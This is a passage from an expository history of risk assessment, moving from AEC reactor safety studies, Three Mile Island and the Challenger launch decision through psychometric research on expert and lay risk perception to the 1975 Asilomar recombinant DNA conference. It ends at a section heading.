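In the early 1960s the AEC relied heavily on the containment building, the strong shell around a reactor, to keep radioactive material in if the fuel melted. In 1966 reviewers realized that the molten fuel in a large reactor might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that until then people had counted on the worst accident having no consequences outside the building. Now they had to argue that a disaster was possible but too improbable to worry about. The safety case therefore depended on a probability that the AEC had failed to calculate a year earlier.

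Few people outside the AEC's leadership knew how serious these doubts were. In the late 1960s the AEC's own safety advisers drafted a letter warning that, without better emergency cooling, future reactors would be "suitable only for rural or remote sites." *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* (Ford, 2022) reports that the commissioners stopped them from sending it. Ford is hardly neutral, since he ran the Union of Concerned Scientists, which fought the AEC over safety, but he takes the story from Wellock's research in the AEC's records. Samuel Jensch, who chaired the board that licensed the Indian Point reactors near New York, later wrote that boards like his might have refused many licenses if they had known of such concerns. The boards were legally required to decide whether each reactor was safe enough, even though they were outsiders in Lippmann's terms.

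Engineers eventually used a method called probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident. They can apply it to disasters that have never happened, because they count smaller failures, such as broken pumps and stuck valves, and work out which combinations would cause a disaster. They do this with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to what happens next, such as whether the emergency cooling works and whether the containment holds. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers use the fault trees to calculate the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

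Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood. Shared causes then disable both pumps 1 time in 1,000, or 0.1 percent of the time. Each pump also fails for its own reasons 0.9 percent of the time, and these separate failures coincide about 0.008 percent of the time. In total, both pumps fail together about 0.108 percent of the time, or about 1 time in 900.

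The reactor now loses both pumps about 11 times as often, although neither pump has become less reliable. If a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the chance of a burst pipe with no working pump rises from 1 in 10 million a year to about 1 in 900,000. A third pump would not help much if the same flood would disable it too.

Reactor manufacturers sometimes calculated very low chances of failure because they neglected causes that could disable several components at once. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that the system for shutting a reactor down in an emergency would fail about once in a thousand times it was needed. General Electric put the chance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Yet a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, told his superiors that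 General Electric was using "fake probabilities."

### Questions that science cannot answer

The AEC's staff settled on an informal goal that a major accident should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, but there was no practical way to check whether a reactor met it. In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. To measure the chance of a very rare reactor accident directly, he wrote, one might have to build 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years. He also gave the example of very low doses of radiation, where an experiment sensitive enough to detect the effect would need about 8 billion mice.

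Weinberg thought scientists could speak about such questions, since an engineer's judgment is still better than a guess, but that they had a duty to say where their science ended. Beyond that point, he thought the public had a right to join in, however inconvenient the experts found it. Although he headed a reactor laboratory, he believed public argument had helped make American reactors safer, and he pointed out that Soviet reactors of a similar type had no containment shells.

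Experts still have an important job under his argument. Engineers can find out how often valves stick, and they can show that General Electric's figure was absurd. They have a harder time showing that nobody has overlooked a way for the reactor to fail.

### The Rasmussen study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the risk from reactors using event trees and fault trees. Hanauer wondered privately whether they should "undertake such a study till we really know how." Others at the AEC had more political hopes for it. The general manager thought it would bury WASH-740. James Schlesinger, the chairman, also expected it to reassure the public, but according to Ford he advised the staff early on to describe deaths, injuries and damage "in the vaguest possible terms." Ramey did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of accidents until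 he had shown that accidents were improbable. Ramey also had a section added that compared reactors with everyday dangers.

Most of these officials seem to have believed that reactors were safe and, like the manager of the chemical plant, to have given false reassurance without lying. Thomas Murley, an AEC staff member who kept notes of the meetings, told Ford, "We all believed our own bullshit back then."

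Rasmussen's team spent three years and about $4 million on the study. Before they finished, Congress split up the AEC and gave reactor regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which did not have to promote reactors (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC published the final report, known as WASH-1400, as the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Officials had thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, so this made it about 50 times more likely than they expected. For a hundred reactors, it meant a 1 in 200 chance each year, or about an 18 percent chance of at least one meltdown in 40 years. But the team concluded that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. Small leaks, human error and causes that disabled several systems at once contributed more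 to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

The summary that most people read gave more prominence to comparisons such as these:

| Type of event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
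| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The comparisons were misleading in two ways. The figures for airplane crashes and fires came from records of real events, while Rasmussen's team had calculated the figures for reactors from a long chain of assumptions. The reactor figures also included only people who would die soon after the accident, as a footnote acknowledged, although radiation can cause fatal cancers decades later. According to the *Introductory Note* by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, the full study reported 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 later cancer deaths in the worst case. The summary selectively gave only the early deaths. Comparing numbers of deaths also left out other things people consider when they judge risks, as later studies found.

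The summary did limit the experts' role in one respect, leaving it to "a broader segment of society than that involved in this study" to decide how much risk was acceptable.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, complained to the NRC about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC asked seven outside reviewers, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues delivered their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* in September 1978. They approved of the study's method but, by the NRC's own account, found that its range of uncertainty was far too narrow and that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. They also thought the summary described the study poorly and did not convey how bad an accident could be.

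Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's study had either overstated or understated the risk, and was sure only that it had understated the uncertainty. The power companies' research institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had most likely overstated the risk. The later record suggests that the study understated it. Ford cites a count of five damaged cores in about 14,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 2,800 reactor-years. This count is only a rough guide to Rasmussen's accuracy, because one of the cores was at Chernobyl, a Soviet design that he did not study, and a single tsunami caused the damage to the three at Fukushima. The Fukushima damage is, however, a good illustration of failures with a shared cause.

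On January 18, 1979, the NRC (1979) issued a statement on the review and withdrew its endorsement of the summary. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) relayed an order that staff from then on send out the study only with the Lewis report and the new statement attached. Four days later, in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky (1979) urged his colleagues to prepare a brief public explanation of the basis on which the NRC licensed reactors, which he said they should have done long before.

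On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened and stuck open, letting more water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system, and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted, although the containment kept in most of the radioactive material. In terms of the two-pump example, the operators' mistake was a shared cause, since someone who believes a reactor has too much water will turn down every pump.

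Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error were among the main dangers, and the NRC made much more use of their work after the accident at Three Mile Island. The summary was written to reassure the public, and the argument over it drew attention away from findings that could have helped regulators and operators. Outside review made the NRC more honest about what it did not know, but it came too late to change how people ran the Three Mile Island reactor.

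### Outsiders inside NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, including a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

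Feynman compared the estimates with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. He thought that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

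NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, the second being *Columbia* in 2003. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about 39 percent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in a million. The real risk must have varied, because NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after *Challenger*, but no plausible adjustment for this would make the managers' figure credible.

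*Challenger* was lost because one of its two solid-fuel boosters leaked. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The second ring was a backup for the first, but cold weather stiffened both. NASA had stopped treating the second ring as a dependable backup in 1982, and then waived its requirement for one.

The forecast for launch morning was below freezing. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA officials and recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53°F, the temperature at the coldest launch so far. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned his managers six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the evidence and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's people then left the line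 for half an hour to talk privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote.

The engineers had presented their case badly. They showed that hot gas had leaked past the rings at 53°F, but it had also leaked at 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. They had left out the flights with no damage. When the presidential commission included those, it found that all four flights at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. Mulloy was entitled to ask for better evidence, but he was asking the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA normally expected contractors to prove that a launch was safe.

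Boisjoly understood the O-rings but had no vote on the launch. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval could have stopped it, but nobody had told them or the crew that Thiokol's engineers objected. In Lippmann's terms, Boisjoly was as much an outsider to the decision as Pesonen had been to the AEC's, even though he worked for the company that made the boosters.

### Concealment or habit

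Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have been trying to reassure the government so that it would keep funding them, or they might have believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

The presidential commission leaned toward blaming the managers. In its report (1986), it criticized managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, where Mulloy worked, for tending to keep serious problems to themselves, and concluded that Thiokol had changed its recommendation to please a major customer. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer who had argued in Florida against the launch, went further in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009, with James Hansen), describing a cover-up after the accident. The commission learned how strongly the engineers had objected only when McDonald spoke up, uninvited, in a closed hearing. Thiokol later took him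 and Boisjoly off their usual work, and gave McDonald a leading part in redesigning the joint only after members of Congress protested.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to meet a schedule. Engineers first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas in 1981. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and called the risk acceptable. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Thiokol's engineers took part too, recommending flight many times before they objected on the night before the launch.

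Vaughan's account explains the years before the Challenger accident better than a cover-up does. Managers trying to hide the damage to the O-rings would hardly have filled NASA's files with reports about it or discussed it openly at flight reviews. Feynman had noticed the same habit of treating each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe, and he compared it to Russian roulette. But that habit does not explain why NASA officials failed to volunteer the engineers' objections after seven people had died, or why Thiokol punished the men who described them.

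The loss of *Columbia* also supports Vaughan's argument. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. When foam hit *Columbia*'s wing, engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers refused. Most of the people who had made the 1986 decision were gone by then, so removing them had not been enough to prevent another accident.

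If Vaughan is right, insiders can misjudge a risk because they have lived with it for so long, and they will pass their confidence on to the public in good faith. Feynman objected that NASA officials had encouraged an ordinary citizen to fly in a dangerous machine as though it were as safe as an airliner. He wrote that NASA owed the public frank information so that citizens could decide how to spend their limited resources.

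## How expert and lay judgments of risk differ, in studies since 1969

Engineers and officials who distrusted the public's judgment of technical dangers had rarely tested it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein noted in *Lay Foibles and Expert Fables in Judgments About Risk* that views about what the public knows and wants often rest on speculation or anecdote. People still use those views to argue about who should make policy. From 1969, researchers gathered better evidence, first by looking at the risks people already lived with and then by asking people about them.

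### What people put up with

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had headed a reactor manufacturer, tried to work out how safe a technology has to be. He assumed that a society learns by trial and error, so the risks it lives with are by now about right for the benefits it gets. If so, the deaths and benefits from familiar activities show how much risk people find acceptable.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Chauncey Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they will accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

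Each of the 1,000 people downwind of the chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of dying in the accident. If skiers accept a risk of that size for a comparable benefit, then by Starr's rule the plant's neighbors would accept it only if it were about 1,000 times safer.

Starr's method cannot distinguish people who accept a risk from people who have no choice. He counted about four deaths a year linked to each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a standard for nuclear plants. A miner who died supplying the coal had at least taken the job. Someone who died from breathing the smoke may never have known the cause, and probably had no say in where the station went. Unless these people were asked, the four deaths are not evidence that they agreed to the risk.

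Later surveys also contradicted Starr's assumption that society had found the right balance between risks and benefits. Slovic and colleagues report that people considered the current risks of most activities too high. The surveys did support Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they find very beneficial. Whether people chose the risk mattered, but so did familiarity, control, fairness, how well people understood the risk, and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

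### Thirty hazards and four groups

In surveys they began publishing in 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, asked four groups about 30 hazards, ranging from smoking and handguns to vaccinations and nuclear power. Three of the groups were lay people: 40 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, 30 college students, and 25 members of a business and professional club called the Active Club. The fourth was 15 people who worked on risk professionally.

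Each person ranked the hazards by risk, gave the least risky a 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club eighth, and the experts twentieth.

*Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a US Energy Department teaching guide, reprints the technical estimates of annual deaths from this research and the League members' own guesses. Here are six of the hazards, with the rank each group gave them for risk:

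| Hazard | Deaths a year, technical estimate | Deaths a year, League estimate | Risk rank, League | Risk rank, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 150,000 | 6,900 | 4 | 2 |
| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 14,000 | 660 | 18 | 9 |
| X-rays | 2,300 | 90 | 22 | 7 |
| Commercial aviation | 130 | 280 | 17 | 16 |
| Nuclear power | 100 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

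The experts' risk scores closely followed the technical death estimates, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lay groups' correlations were 0.62 (League), 0.56 (Active Club) and 0.50 (students). In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that the experts treated "risk" and annual deaths as the same thing.

Lay people evidently meant something other than annual deaths by "risk". League members thought nuclear power killed about 20 people in an average year, the lowest figure they gave for any of the 30 hazards, and still ranked it the riskiest. The students also gave it their lowest figure, 27. An engineer who assured these people that reactors kill very few people in a normal year would have told them something they already believed. The technical estimate was higher than theirs, although it was a compromise between figures that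 ranged from 16 to 600.

The respondents worried about an abnormal year. Slovic's team asked them how many times more people each hazard would kill in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25 percent implied at least 100,000. *Rating the Risks* contrasts these answers with the worst case in Rasmussen's reactor study but counts only its 3,300 early deaths, which makes the public look more mistaken than it was. With the later cancer deaths included, a guess of 10,000 was well within the worst case, though 100,000 was not.

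### Dread and the unknown

Slovic's team also asked people to rate the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose to face the risk, whether they can control it, whether the harm is immediate, and whether science understands it. They rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic.

Many of these ratings were correlated. People who called a risk voluntary, for example, usually also called it familiar and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scales with a few underlying ones. Similarly, students who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry and physics, so a single score for mathematical ability captures much of the information in the separate grades.

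Two factors accounted for most of the pattern. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people find it frightening, uncontrollable, likely to kill, and capable of causing a catastrophe. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, if people can't tell when they are exposed, if the harm is delayed, or if scientists don't understand it well. Some later studies found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Dread mattered most. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

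Technical estimates of deaths from commercial aviation and nuclear power were nearly the same. League members guessed that airliners killed 14 times as many people as reactors, yet ranked aviation 16 places lower for risk. Passengers choose to fly and know that planes crash, and most of those who die in a crash were aboard. People near a reactor may have had no choice about it. They can't see or smell radiation, any cancer may appear decades later, and one accident could contaminate a large area.

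The number of deaths does not fully measure the consequences of even a single accident. Some analysts proposed to measure the harm to society from an accident that kills N people as N raised to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.2, an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. This treats the chemical plant as worse than a factory whose small accidents are expected to kill the same number of people in total. But Slovic and colleagues noticed that no formula of this kind could explain Three Mile Island. The accident killed nobody immediately, so it should have done society almost no harm, yet it changed the whole nuclear industry. They suggested that people took it as a sign of future trouble, which was reasonable, since the operators had misunderstood what their reactor was doing.

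Almost 40 years later, a close repeat of the 1978 survey with a varied group of Americans produced nearly the same ranking of risks and again found two factors, dread and uncertainty. Dread had become more influential and depended more on whether people faced a risk by choice and could control it.

The averages obscure differences between people, however. Some rate beneficial technologies as low in risk and vice versa, while others see the same activities as both risky and beneficial. The researchers also chose which characteristics people would rate. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky instead asked people how similar two hazards were, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard characteristics were very different. Slovic and colleagues accepted that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

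Other critics thought the questionnaires left out politics. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued in 1982 that disputes over risk were really about whether decision-making institutions were legitimate and who got the benefits and the dangers. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk still helps policymakers, even if it can't settle every question. That seems right, but residents who can only rate a chemical plant for dread cannot tell researchers that the company should have asked permission.

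### Mistakes about numbers and objections to the arrangement

Lay people do misjudge how many people die from different causes, sometimes badly. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. People thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide killed about as many as stroke, which killed 11 times as many.

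In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) attribute much of the error in lay judgments of risk to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Murders and tornadoes are memorable, while diabetes kills people one at a time and seldom makes the news. Two American newspapers, one on each coast, ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' errors closely matched the coverage. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what their readers already care about.

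The wording of a question also affects the answer. People asked how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die gave an average answer of 393. Others were told that 80 million Americans catch it in a normal year and asked how many of them die, and their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000. This calls for caution in using a single survey question to show that the public exaggerates or ignores a danger, and in relying on the League's figure of 20 deaths from nuclear power.

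Better statistics can correct a mistaken belief about strokes, but they can't settle whether it is fair to put a dangerous plant beside people who never agreed to it. Fear of catastrophe involves both facts and values. Whether a reactor accident could kill 100,000 people is a factual question, and availability may well inflate people's answers, since they associate reactors with nuclear weapons. The same people don't dread X-rays, which also expose them to radiation. But two people who have the facts right can still disagree about how much worse it is to lose 1,000 people at once than one by one.

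Peter Sandman, an American adviser on risk communication, popularized a similar distinction in the 1980s with his formula "risk equals hazard plus outrage." Hazard meant what engineers usually call risk, which is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Outrage meant the things that make people angry or afraid, such as whether they chose the risk, whether it is fair, and whether they trust the people responsible. Sandman complained that experts pay too little attention to outrage and the public too little to hazard. He considered outrage as real as hazard, and thought companies often caused it by treating people badly.

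The formula can't be calculated, because deaths and distrust have no common unit. It can still remind managers that apologizing, listening or giving up some control may do more than another chart of accident statistics. It can also mislead them, because the word "outrage" makes a claim about fairness sound like a mood. A company that calms its neighbors without making the plant safer has improved only its public relations. Letting the neighbors hire their own inspector may reduce both the outrage and the hazard, since the inspector might find a faulty valve.

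### Whether experts judge better

The correlation of 0.92 does not establish that experts see risks accurately and the public does not, though it is often read that way. The 15 experts, who included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, were professionals in risk assessment, but none could have specialized in every hazard they rated, from handguns and surgery to food coloring and reactors. The correlation also depended on what they meant by "risk". Someone who uses the word to mean annual deaths will match the death figures better than someone equally well informed who uses it more broadly. When Slovic and colleagues asked lay people specifically about deaths, their estimates came closer to the technical ones than their risk scores did.

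In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies comparing the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay people differed in social and demographic ways that affect how people judge risk. If most of the experts are well-paid men and half the lay people are women, for example, a difference between the groups may have little to do with expertise. Lay groups can also differ widely from each other; the Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places below where the League ranked it.

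Rowe and Wright's finding that good evidence is lacking does not show that experts are no better. A fairer test would ask experts about their own field. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) tried this in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, comparing underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, with university students. They asked for frequencies of death so that the meaning of "risk" could not confuse the results. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked causes of death well and had similar biases about the actual numbers.

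Students can do quite well at estimating death statistics, because everyone has heard of heart attacks and car crashes. The result is weak evidence of whether a student could estimate how often a reactor's relief valve sticks, since engineers have records of this that the student has never seen.

The experts' advantage shrinks when they lack records and have to rely on judgment. In 1976 Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the right answer, and all seven ranges missed. If their errors were independent, seven well-judged ranges would all miss only 1 time in 128. But they were all studying the same embankment, so they may have shared a mistaken assumption.

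Experts may also fail to notice what is missing from an analysis. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems." Some people saw a shortened tree without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief such as theft or vandalism. Judging by the answers of those who saw the full tree, students with the shortened tree should have put about 47 percent of failures under "other," but they put 14 percent there. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience also underestimated what the shortened tree left out, putting about 22 percent under "other" when they should have put 44 percent.

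*Facts vs. Fears* describes the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. They did somewhat better than that description suggests, since they allowed for about two-fifths of what was missing and the students for only about one-sixth. But only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree, and they still overlooked most of what it left out, even though they repaired the machine for a living. People who assess a new reactor have much less experience of how it fails.

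Real accidents have followed the same pattern. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate the chance of failure. After the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction. Lewis's reviewers had also found that Rasmussen's team understated its uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues point out that the team had set its ranges with a procedure that psychologists already knew produced overconfidence.

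These expert mistakes don't show whether the public would have done better, and the same research found lay people to be just as overconfident. When people gave odds of a million to one that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 90 percent of the time. People can still argue over whether such findings support or undermine rule by experts, but the findings do mean that an expert's confidence is a poor substitute for the evidence behind it.

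### When experts disagree, or worry more

Experts also differ from each other, in ways that knowledge of the hazard doesn't fully explain. In a survey of the Society of Toxicology, members disagreed sharply over whether animal tests can predict a chemical's effect on people, and toxicologists in industry, universities and government gave different answers about chemical risks. The political scientists Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported in 1993 that life scientists saw more danger in nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and that university scientists saw more than those who worked for federal agencies or as business consultants. With Slovic, they later found that among physical scientists, women rated nuclear risks higher than men did.

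These surveys can't show which group was right. A scientist's employer may influence her views, but people who already think a technology is safe may also be more willing to work for the industry that makes it. Either way, a company or agency can change the opinion it gets by consulting different experts. A panel of reactor engineers and a panel of biologists could disagree about the same waste site even if both were competent and honest.

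Experts sometimes worry more than the public does. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared a survey of American nanotechnology scientists with a telephone poll of the public. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of a few atoms or molecules. More than 30 percent of the scientists were concerned that it might harm human health, compared with about 20 percent of the public. The scientists were also more concerned about new kinds of pollution, while the public worried more about losing privacy and jobs.

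The scientists may have worried more because they knew how few safety studies existed. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology at the time, so telling them what the scientists knew might well have made them more afraid.

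## Genetic engineering, contaminated sheep and BSE, 1974–2003

Like nanotechnologists after them, some molecular biologists worried about their own field more than the public did. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another, and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Some of them began to fear what they might make with it.

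### The biologists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of his work. A newly discovered enzyme then made splicing much easier (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). When biologists heard at a conference in June 1973 what the enzyme could do, they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

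The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which published its answer in *Science* the following July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signers, who included two inventors of the technique, said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile experiments. They also asked for an international meeting of "involved scientists."

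The Manhattan Project's physicists had settled in secret whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The biologists published their concerns about genetic engineering while they were still unsure whether the work was dangerous, so anyone could object before it resumed. But they invited mostly other biologists to help find the answer.

### Who went to Asilomar

The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson's list has only 16 journalists. The organizers mostly invited people who were doing the research, considering it, or expert in its hazards. Journalists could attend if they published nothing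 until the meeting ended.

Even the expertise was lopsided, since many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of ecologists. Most of the people in the room were insiders, in Lippmann's sense, on splicing DNA but not on how bacteria spread.

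The program included ethical and legal concerns, but most of it was technical. On the third day the organizers handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. That evening a panel of lawyers told them that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say, and described the lawsuits they might face. By Fredrickson's account, this mainly made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

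On the last morning the organizers presented a statement they had written overnight. Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording. Berg called for a show of hands anyway, and only four or five people voted against the statement. One of them was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions.

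### The rules and the missing questions

The agreed principle was that precautions should match the estimated risk. In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
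| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps germs in, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Organisms whose effects could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

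The new idea was to breed weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Physical containment and weakened bacteria are less likely to fail together than the two reactor pumps were, because a careless technician who lets a bacterium out doesn't make it hardier. Some experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. On February 28, the day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

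The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, said that the Asilomar meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends." It excluded genetically altering human beings and possible abuses of the research. Twenty-five years later, one of the four nonscientists who had attended brought many of the meeting's leaders back, along with historians, ethicists and officials. He recalled in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they agreed the meeting had succeeded only because its organizers had limited the discussion to safety. When scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, GMWatch argued that leaving scientists to regulate themselves now looked "entirely inadequate," since they can alter plants, animals and people as well as bacteria.

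Narrowing the discussion probably made agreement possible in four days, and the disasters people feared have not happened. But safety could not be separated from questions of value. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale had suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer. Watson replied that those who died might have no connection to the experiments and no share in the fame. They disagreed about who may impose a risk on whom, which more data on *E. coli* could not have settled.

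### Cambridge asks its residents

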